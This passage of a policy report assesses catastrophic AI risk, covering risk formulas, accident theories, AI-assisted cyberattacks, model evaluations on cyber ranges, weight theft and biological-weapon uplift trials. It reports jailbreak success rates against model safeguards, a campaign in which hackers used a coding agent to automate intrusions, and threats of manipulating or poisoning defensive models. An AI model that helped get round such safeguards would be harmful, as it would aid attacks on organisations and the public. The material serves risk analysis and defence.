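Brown and Cox had already answered a similar defence, in which a supporter of the formula quoted the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. They replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that nothing guarantees this model is useful, and that correlations can reverse its ranking of risks. This is a serious objection to using the formula to share out grants, but it has less force against FAS, which assigns no scores and doesn't use the formula to rank anything.

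Even without numbers, the formula works as a checklist. An official can ask which factor each measure would reduce, and notice if a plan addresses only one. The National Research Council found such a gap at the Department of Homeland Security, which had concentrated on hardening buildings and neglected how well people cope and recover. Because the factors are multiplied, the government need not reduce all of them. If it can keep one close to zero, the others matter much less, though for an event that could kill millions, that factor has to be very close to zero.

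Rough numbers can also help when a measure lowers one factor but raises another, because the measure reduces risk only if the first change outweighs the second. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain. A levee that halves the chance of flooding therefore reduces expected losses only if the value of the property behind it less than doubles. The same test applies to a hospital that lets an AI agent repair its software. The agent may halve the chance that an intruder gets in, but an intruder who took control of the agent could do far more damage.

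The formula cannot rank biological, nuclear and cyber risks against one another. The National Research Council advised against combining even terrorism and natural disasters in a single number, because the harms differ in kind. How much weight each kind deserves is a political question. Averages are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes, which is a large limitation for a study of global risk. An average of 20 expected deaths a year could mean about 20 deaths every year, or a yearly chance of one in 50,000 that a million people die. Willis and his colleagues at RAND used averages for simplicity, but acknowledged that averages often misrepresent extreme events.

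### Accidents without an attacker

Splitting threat into intent and capability suits terrorism but not accidents. Taken literally, it makes the risk zero whenever nobody intends harm. FAS does not take it literally and includes inadvertent failures in its analysis. It also draws on two theories of how organisations manage hazardous technology.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody expects (complexity), and one step follows another so fast that operators cannot contain a failure (tight coupling). Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a valve stuck open while a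 light in the control room suggested that it had closed, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow of cooling water. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*.

High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini were among its early theorists. Researchers in this tradition credit good safety records to particular habits. Staff watch for small signs of trouble and learn from mistakes and near misses, and those close to a problem can halt the operation.

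The two theories lead to different predictions about AI. Perrow's implies that connecting AI systems to one another and to fast-moving operations will cause accidents that tests of each model would not reveal. In automated trading, an early example, programs that each work as intended can together cause price swings. The remedy is to loosen the coupling, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading after a sharp fall, or to keep AI out of some systems. High-reliability theory implies that organisations with similar AI systems will have very different safety records, depending on how carefully they test, monitor and supervise those systems.

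FAS doubts that the conditions for high reliability will be easy to reproduce. The organisations that achieved it were tightly controlled, whereas AI systems often cross companies and countries. Their staff could also see what was going wrong and intervene in time, which is harder with fast, opaque AI systems. Competition discourages caution, and people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Both theories also assume that people remain in charge, which may not be true if AI systems become actors themselves.

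FAS calls the two theories complementary, and for most purposes they are, since an organisation can make its systems less tightly coupled and also run them carefully. They conflict over whether to build a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A follower of Perrow might refuse to build it, while a high-reliability researcher might try to manage it well. FAS does not say which view should prevail. A good safety record would not show which is right, because a long run without disaster may reflect skill or luck. Comparing incident rates at organisations that use similar AI but manage it differently would be more informative, provided they report incidents honestly.

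### What counts as harm, and to whom

The RAND definition of consequence requires a separate calculation for each kind of damage, such as deaths or lost property. FAS instead describes harm along three dimensions. Magnitude runs from a local disruption to large-scale loss of life. The temporal profile is how soon the effects appear and how long they last. "Systemic depth" is how far the harm reaches into political, economic and social life, and how hard it is to repair. A harm can be small on one dimension and large on another. For example, a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material, might kill few people but cause widespread panic and years of economic disruption.

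FAS describes a range from small, frequent errors, such as a faulty targeting recommendation that someone quickly corrects, to rare disasters, such as a misread signal that leads to nuclear escalation. Small errors matter because they accumulate and can reduce operators' trust in their systems. FAS provides no scale for any of the dimensions, so two analysts could rate the same event differently. Still, the list helps analysts avoid overlooking a dimension. The National Research Council saw no analysis at the Department of Homeland Security that counted social disruption, although causing it is probably a common aim of terrorists.

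Total harm also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. FAS expects civilians to be especially exposed to mistaken strikes, disinformation and infrastructure failures. It asks whether countries with little money to invest in AI will bear more of the harm. Allies with different testing standards may find it harder to fight together, and one ally's failure could damage trust among the rest. FAS also counts a loss of democratic accountability as a harm. When many people and machines contribute to a decision, citizens may not know whom to hold responsible. FAS does not estimate the size of any of these unequal effects.

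The damage from a failure depends partly on how leaders react to it, and FAS describes four errors they may make. They may treat an AI system's output as more objective than it is. They may decide it is "better safe than sorry" and take precautions that make escalation more likely. They may try to end uncertainty by acting when they should seek more information, and they may come to value speed above deliberation. The second error shows why the factors in the formula are hard to separate, because when a government that fears an attack puts its forces on alert, its rival sees a new threat.

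FAS cites no studies of these four errors, but it suggests exploring them with wargames, in which participants play out a crisis under pressure. The warning against hasty action is in tension with FAS's advice that governments should not wait for definitive evidence about AI, but the two are compatible if leaders consider how easily they could reverse each step. Creating a team to test AI models is easier to reverse than moving military forces, because a rival will remember the move even if the forces withdraw.

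### Tracing the steps to a catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes another approach, tracing the pathways by which six risks might unfold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway leads from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For the weapons, the hazard is an AI model that could help to make them, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

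Chin also classifies the risks by seven characteristics:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from a model's abilities or its failures
- whether people, AI systems or both cause it
- whether one AI system or several interacting systems are involved
- whether it unfolds in a straight line or through feedback and cascades
- whether it reaches people outside the activity that caused it
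- whether it is a direct effect or a later result of one

The answers point to different remedies. Companies can check their customers' identities to deter deliberate misuse, but to prevent accidents they need to investigate what causes failures. Accidents fit this scheme more easily than FAS's formula because a hazard does not require intent. Some of the classifications are questionable. Chin rates the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as largely confined to those directly involved, which hardly fits a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

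Unlike the three broad factors, pathways show officials where they could intervene. They give no probabilities by themselves, but analysts can estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply these estimates. The RAND formula is a very short chain of this kind. Longer chains can make the risk look too low because the result covers only one route. For example, five steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 3%, but an attacker who fails at one step may try another way. Analysts therefore also need to estimate the risk from the routes that remain open.

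## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

An AI model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on risk depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy and cheap it is to attack compared with preventing attacks or limiting their damage. In a background paper for the project's cybersecurity roundtable, Stephenson explained that governments can reduce risk by spreading a new AI ability quickly if it favours defenders, but that restricting it may be safer if it favours attackers.

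There may be no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Stephenson quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn, who considers the field "too multifaceted" for one. Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage. In a 2007 experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, 30 lines of malicious code shook a 27-ton generator to pieces.

### The gap between exploit and patch

Suppose someone discloses a flaw in software that a hospital uses. Ten days later, attackers have an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. The software's maker also needs 10 days to write a patch that corrects the flaw, and the hospital takes another 20 days to test and install it. The hospital is therefore exposed for 20 days, from day 10 to day 30.

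Now suppose AI makes some of this work ten times faster:

| What AI speeds up | Exploit ready | Patch written | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |
| Writing the exploit | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 | 29 |
| Writing the patch | Day 10 | Day 1 | Day 21 | 11 |
| Writing both | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 21 | 20 |
| Writing both, and installing the patch | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 |

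If AI lets attackers write the exploit nine days sooner and the vendor release the patch nine days sooner, the hospital is exposed for as long as before. The 20 days of testing and installing remain, and they would be hard to shorten with a better model because the hospital has to check that the patch won't break its other equipment and find a time when it can take the system offline.

Finding flaws faster can add to the hospital's work, because there are more patches to install. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on the number of patches. By November 2026, big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand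 in a month. Each patch protects the organisations that install it, but it can also draw attackers' attention to the flaw in organisations that haven't.

The NCSC's advice addresses this delay. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems also gives some protection against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

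The example leaves out who finds a flaw first. A maker that finds and patches its own flaws early can reduce the exposure to zero, while an attacker who finds one first can use it before anyone starts work on a patch. The example also leaves out the many attacks that rely on deceiving people, which a patch can't fix. Stephenson cites a 2016 estimate that 91% of cyberattacks begin with a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into handing over a password or opening a harmful file.

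### The roundtable's five findings

The first of FAS's five findings from the roundtable of 17 July 2025 was that attackers had adopted AI only gradually, using it to improve existing methods such as phishing. One participant said that criminals made plenty of money without AI and had no reason to replace tools that worked. Defenders were also slow to adopt AI, because security staff already received more alerts than they could handle and firms in regulated industries had to be able to explain what their AI tools did. Participants expected AI to help defenders fix software flaws, which would push attackers towards deceiving people with better phishing messages and faked voices.

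The second finding was that AI agents might change this. Agents were still unreliable on long tasks, but participants warned that even an agent that can work alone only briefly could speed up an attack. They recalled the Morris worm of 1988, a simple program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much further than its author intended.

Participants also thought frontier AI companies guarded their model weights poorly, with security closer to a university's or a start-up's than to that of an organisation holding national secrets. They attributed weak security in general to incentives. A company bears the full cost of better protection, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and other firms, so it tends to spend too little. It is also often unclear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

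The fifth finding concerned "translation capacity", FAS's term for the government's ability to understand new AI systems well enough to buy, regulate or respond to them. Most people with that knowledge work for a few companies. Participants saw the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, as the natural place to build this expertise, but thought it had too few staff and too little money. Officials therefore depended heavily on what companies chose to tell them.

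The findings on incentives and government expertise don't depend on the abilities of any particular model, so they should go out of date slowly. The finding on attackers describes what they were doing in mid-2025, and within four months there was evidence that their behaviour had changed.

### What attackers have done since

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers who had misused its model Claude. SecureWorld's article *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems and collecting data. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the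 Chinese state.

If AI does 80–90% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But the figure measures how much labour the hackers saved, not how many of the 30 organisations they entered. It also comes from Anthropic, whose product, Claude, the hackers used. The company was well placed to see what Claude had done, but outsiders cannot easily check its estimate.

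FAS did not change the finding about attackers when it published its memo two months later. That still looked reasonable for a while. As late as 22 September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months after that, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) summarises its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Security professionals had built software that directs AI agents through much of an attack, so that they could test their own defences. Attackers were using this software with cheap open models (models whose weights anyone can download) or with commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster and searched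 more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run in large numbers.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were "noisy" (easy to detect), though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It gave no figure for the rise, and its evidence may miss attackers who use AI more carefully, because they are harder to notice.

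Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports of more advanced use, in which suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. The paper does not confirm these reports, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence and has an interest in demand for it.

Stephenson described to the roundtable's participants a Google DeepMind framework that separates three ways AI can help attackers: giving them skills they lacked, letting them work faster and at greater volume, and carrying out whole operations on its own. The NCSC's report is mainly evidence of the increase in speed and volume. Anthropic's case comes closer to autonomous operation, although people still did part of the work.

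The experts were right about attackers' methods, which remained familiar sixteen months later, but their description of the scale is out of date. The participant who said that criminals had no reason to change also supplied a likely explanation, which is that once agents became cheap enough, attackers could make more money by using them. The NCSC's account describes technical weaknesses that organisations had left open and doesn't mention the expected move towards deceiving people. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the agency was writing about attacks by agents, not fraud.

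### What models can do in tests

The strongest evidence about AI's abilities comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or AI systems can practise attacks safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs several, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the advance was not limited to one company.

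The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none, because the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a well-designed company network. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

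Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

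Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. But all twelve runs took place on the same network, so they are much better evidence of how consistently the model could break into that network than of how it would do on others.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on a wider range of targets, including real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The gains are large, but the results are far below the perfect score on Zero Energy. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's ratings do not closely match what is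 difficult for AI.

The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the attacker. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, nobody was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with attacks.

The lack of a security team is less unrealistic than it sounds. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes test intrusions by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency at two operators of critical infrastructure. The testers gained extensive control at both, and only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a security team can miss an intruder.

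Safeguards make a bigger difference, though they don't stop every attempt. OpenAI tested whether jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, could get its models to help with forbidden cyber tasks. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. Someone who fails can try again, but repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the account.

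The institute tested some of the best models in the world with their safeguards removed, while many of the attackers the NCSC saw were using cheap open models. The results on Zero Energy are therefore a better guide to what ordinary attackers may be able to do later than to what they do now. How much later depends on how quickly open models catch up and whether anyone steals the weights of the best models.

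### What defenders gain

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that AI currently helps attackers more. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defensive system that blocks the wrong traffic can shut down the business it is supposed to protect. In Chismon's view, a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. He quotes the researcher Halvar Flake, who calls offensive problems technical and defensive problems political.

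This is convincing for a hospital or bank that has to keep its systems running. It applies less to the companies that make the software. They can let AI search a copy of their own program for flaws, write a patch and run thousands of tests before any customer installs it. Mistakes the AI makes on that copy don't shut down customers' systems, and the company can check that the exploit no longer works once the flaw is patched. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a flaw that human auditors had missed, and Google fixed it. The record number of patches in 2026 suggests that software makers are already benefiting from AI in this way.

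AI may therefore favour defenders where people write software and attackers where people run it. The exposure example fits this pattern, since AI can speed up writing a patch much more easily than installing it at the hospital.

Machine-checked proofs could eliminate some software flaws before anyone has to patch them. Developers state exactly what a program must never do, such as read data outside the memory it has been given, and write a mathematical proof that it cannot do so. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only a limited number. Such proofs used to take specialists years, so only a few critical programs had them. AI that can write proofs makes the method practical for more software, and users need not trust the AI's reasoning because the checker catches faulty steps.

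People who rely on a proof still need to trust the statement that was proved. A program can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the developers forgot to rule something out. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, and old programs remain in use long after safer ones exist.

Defenders can also use the attackers' tools. If an agent can find a way into a company's network for $168, the company can pay for the same search and close the route it finds. But the network is live, so a careless agent might disrupt it. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging each further use by how far its effects reach, how serious and predictable they are, how critical the system is, and whether people can reverse the action. The NCSC is building a system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and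 fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

Using AI for defence also gives attackers a new target. They may be able to manipulate the model that protects a network or tamper with its training data. Stephenson warned that if many organisations rely on the same few models, a flaw in one could expose all of them at once.

### Why stolen weights might matter

A company that offers its model as a service can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. It loses all of these controls if someone steals the weights. The thief can run the model privately, retrain it to stop refusing, and keep it indefinitely. The tests on Zero Energy, with safeguards switched off, give a rough idea of the capabilities the thief would have.

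In another background paper for the roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI argued for treating model weights as a national security asset. By mid-2025, training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and stealing one would cost vastly less. A rival state could use a stolen model for espionage or military work, and criminals could adapt it for fraud. Chaudhry drew on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study that listed 38 ways to steal or compromise weights and five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the best intelligence services. An employee could also steal a model, so he recommended giving very few people access and requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies one.

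Such measures are expensive and slow researchers down. Strict vetting could also exclude foreign staff, on whom American AI companies rely. The experts at the roundtable still thought that existing security was far from adequate, although FAS cites no audit of any company to support this.

One objection is that stealing a model's weights would gain the thief very little. If open models trail the best ones by months at most, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, anyone willing to wait can legally download something nearly as good for free. A Booz Allen test of 18 models on a live network offers some support. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed the attack. Adding cheap software to direct the models then closed the gap. If such software can make up for a weaker model, stolen weights are worth less.

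Participants at the roundtable replied that even when rivals are close behind, a stolen model could add to the dangerous abilities of a state or a smaller group, particularly one that could not train such a model itself. The claim is stronger for states, because a small group would still need a lot of specialised computing power to run a frontier model, though it could try to rent it.

The value of a few months' lead also depends on how much models improve in that time. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported the first success against its small, weakly defended network. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into a hardened network in every run. At that pace, a thief who gained seven months would have had a much more capable model than everyone else. A thief who remained undetected inside an AI company could keep the lead by stealing each new model.

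Secrecy also makes a stolen model harder to defend against. When a company publishes an open model, defenders can download it too, find out what it can do and prepare. If a company doesn't know that someone has copied its weights, it cannot warn anyone. Participants worried about this because organisations often take a long time to discover intrusions and sometimes learn of them only from outsiders.

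Better security at AI companies would mainly delay attackers' access to the strongest models, since comparable open models are likely to follow. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and patch flaws with the strongest models. A hospital that takes 20 days to install a patch could complete several rounds of patching in a few months.

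## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Researchers can test an AI model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated company network, but they cannot ask people to make a biological weapon. Instead, they give people harmless substitute tasks and measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available help. The comparison matters because much biological knowledge is already public. Even if a chatbot's answer looks alarming, it provides almost no uplift if a student could find the same information in a textbook in ten minutes.

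How AI can help depends on the user's expertise. A novice might need a chatbot to explain a method and work out why an attempt failed. A trained biologist can already do this within one specialty, but a chatbot may help them work faster or advise them on a neighbouring field. Biologists also use biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose a new one. These tools are little use to someone who cannot interpret or test the results, but they might let an expert attempt something they previously could not.

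### What the roundtable concluded

FAS and FLI brought more than 50 experts to a Washington hotel on 12 June 2025 to discuss these possibilities. Attendees included officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, and staff from two congressional offices. In its memo on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), FAS reported broad agreement that AI was changing biological risk. Some participants stressed that chatbots could bring sensitive knowledge to many more people. Others were more concerned that design tools could "raise the ceiling" on what skilled people can do.

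They disagreed about how soon either effect would matter. Some expected design tools to shorten the cycle of trial and error in research. Others pointed out that biological data are patchy, that the same experiment often gives different results in different places, and that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In a background paper, Lim described a similar split among biosecurity experts. Some consider biological weapons inevitable, while others think the barriers to developing them are high.

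Participants also thought testing was too slow. One said the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. The other background papers show that the evidence was limited. Chaudhry cited a RAND exercise in which teams planned biological attacks. The plans of teams with a chatbot were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. An OpenAI test of GPT-4 had found at most "mild uplift". Stephenson noted that Anthropic had nevertheless added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model's knowledge of weapons-related science was improving.

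Despite this uncertainty, participants thought governments and companies could reduce the risk straight away with several layers of defence. FAS concluded that many of the gravest possibilities "remain speculative".

### Is knowledge what stops attackers?

The usual argument for concern has three premises: AI gives people knowledge they don't have, lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, and some people want to attack. If all three are true, better AI will make attacks more likely.

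History supports the third premise. Chaudhry mentions a cult's 1984 poisonings and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. He adds that most attempts by non-state groups failed because obtaining, growing and using pathogens was too complicated. That also gives some support to the second premise, but "complicated" covers practical skill and access to materials as well as knowledge.

To see why the difference matters, suppose an attacker must work out what to do, carry out the laboratory work, and then use the result. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the previous step succeeded.

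| | Working out what to do | Laboratory work | Using the result | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| AI helps greatly with the first step | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| AI makes the first step certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| AI doubles the chance at every step | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.048 |

Raising the first probability from 0.2 to 0.8 makes success four times as likely, but the attacker still fails more than 97% of the time. Even perfect knowledge cannot raise the overall chance of success above 0.03, because the other two steps are just as hard. Modest help with all three steps increases the danger more than perfect help with one. A chatbot that can also guide someone through the practical work is therefore more worrying than one that can only explain a method.

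The number of people who try also matters. If ten people make independent attempts without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.06. With AI's help on the first step, it rises to 0.24. If the prospect of that help also leads 30 people to try instead of ten, it rises to 0.72, twelve times the original figure. Each person's chance of success can therefore stay low while the risk to everyone else becomes serious. AI can be dangerous even if the second premise is only partly true, but the danger that better knowledge adds depends on how true the premise is.

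### Answers on a screen

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks are now too easy to distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the hard ones, which experts think are more relevant to real risks.

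AI can give novices much of this ability for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a science background worked on six sets over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on the remaining two sets, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could use AI.

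Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that people weren't using them as well as they could. Most of the results for written questions come from only ten people, but the effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

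A much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage when people had to write a whole plan. Its 527 participants, who had at most limited training in the relevant science, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and 139 of them worked on biology. Some had an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

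The researchers, most of whom worked at Amazon, called uplift "material" if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Uplift met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological weapons, which showed the least uplift of the four fields. The standard is strict, since a model that greatly helped people write new plans but didn't help them improve existing ones would fail it.

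The two studies are compatible, because a person can answer more questions correctly and still leave a gap that makes a plan unworkable. The studies also used different models, and the Amazon team's findings apply only to the one it tested.

Some companies draw stronger conclusions than their tests support. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices who planned with the company's new model, Beam, to novices who used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would increase the risk. But Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, based on a small sample with one extreme result. A comparison of two models cannot establish that, because both might help a lot compared with the internet. A small trial can also easily miss a real difference.

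### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction.

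Participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether AI helped, though the result looks like no uplift. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

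Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they learned about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

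Participants in the AI group could use o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists. A high score on virology questions does not establish practical ability. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know which facts matter, how to describe them, or whether the answer makes sense. The novice then has to carry out the advice by hand and get a long series of such steps right. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone perform a technique teaches things that text cannot. Other AI tests may also fail to measure the ability people use them to judge.

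### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later analysis found that AI had given participants bad advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not be the only reason for the poor results. Before trying to join pieces of DNA, participants had to choose suitable ones on a computer, a task that AI should be good at. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones.

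Only 29 people had used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably too optimistic, since those who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show more uplift.

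Some researchers think inexperience was never much of a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. According to the paper, someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. It argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

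The trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder. But after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, at most one person in fifteen in either group had completed the three main tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials and avoid attracting attention, neither of which the trial tested.

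Automation could make manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Chaudhry warned the roundtable about cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the work. Only some of these companies screen requests for dangerous experiments. In the chain above, a robot that carried out an AI model's instructions would raise the second probability as well as the first.

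### What a laboratory result says about an outbreak

A novice who succeeds at a laboratory task would still have much more to do to cause an epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how success at laboratory tasks was related to causing an epidemic.

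Before the results were known, the respondents' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The virologists' median was 40%, the furthest from the actual 5.2%. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result.

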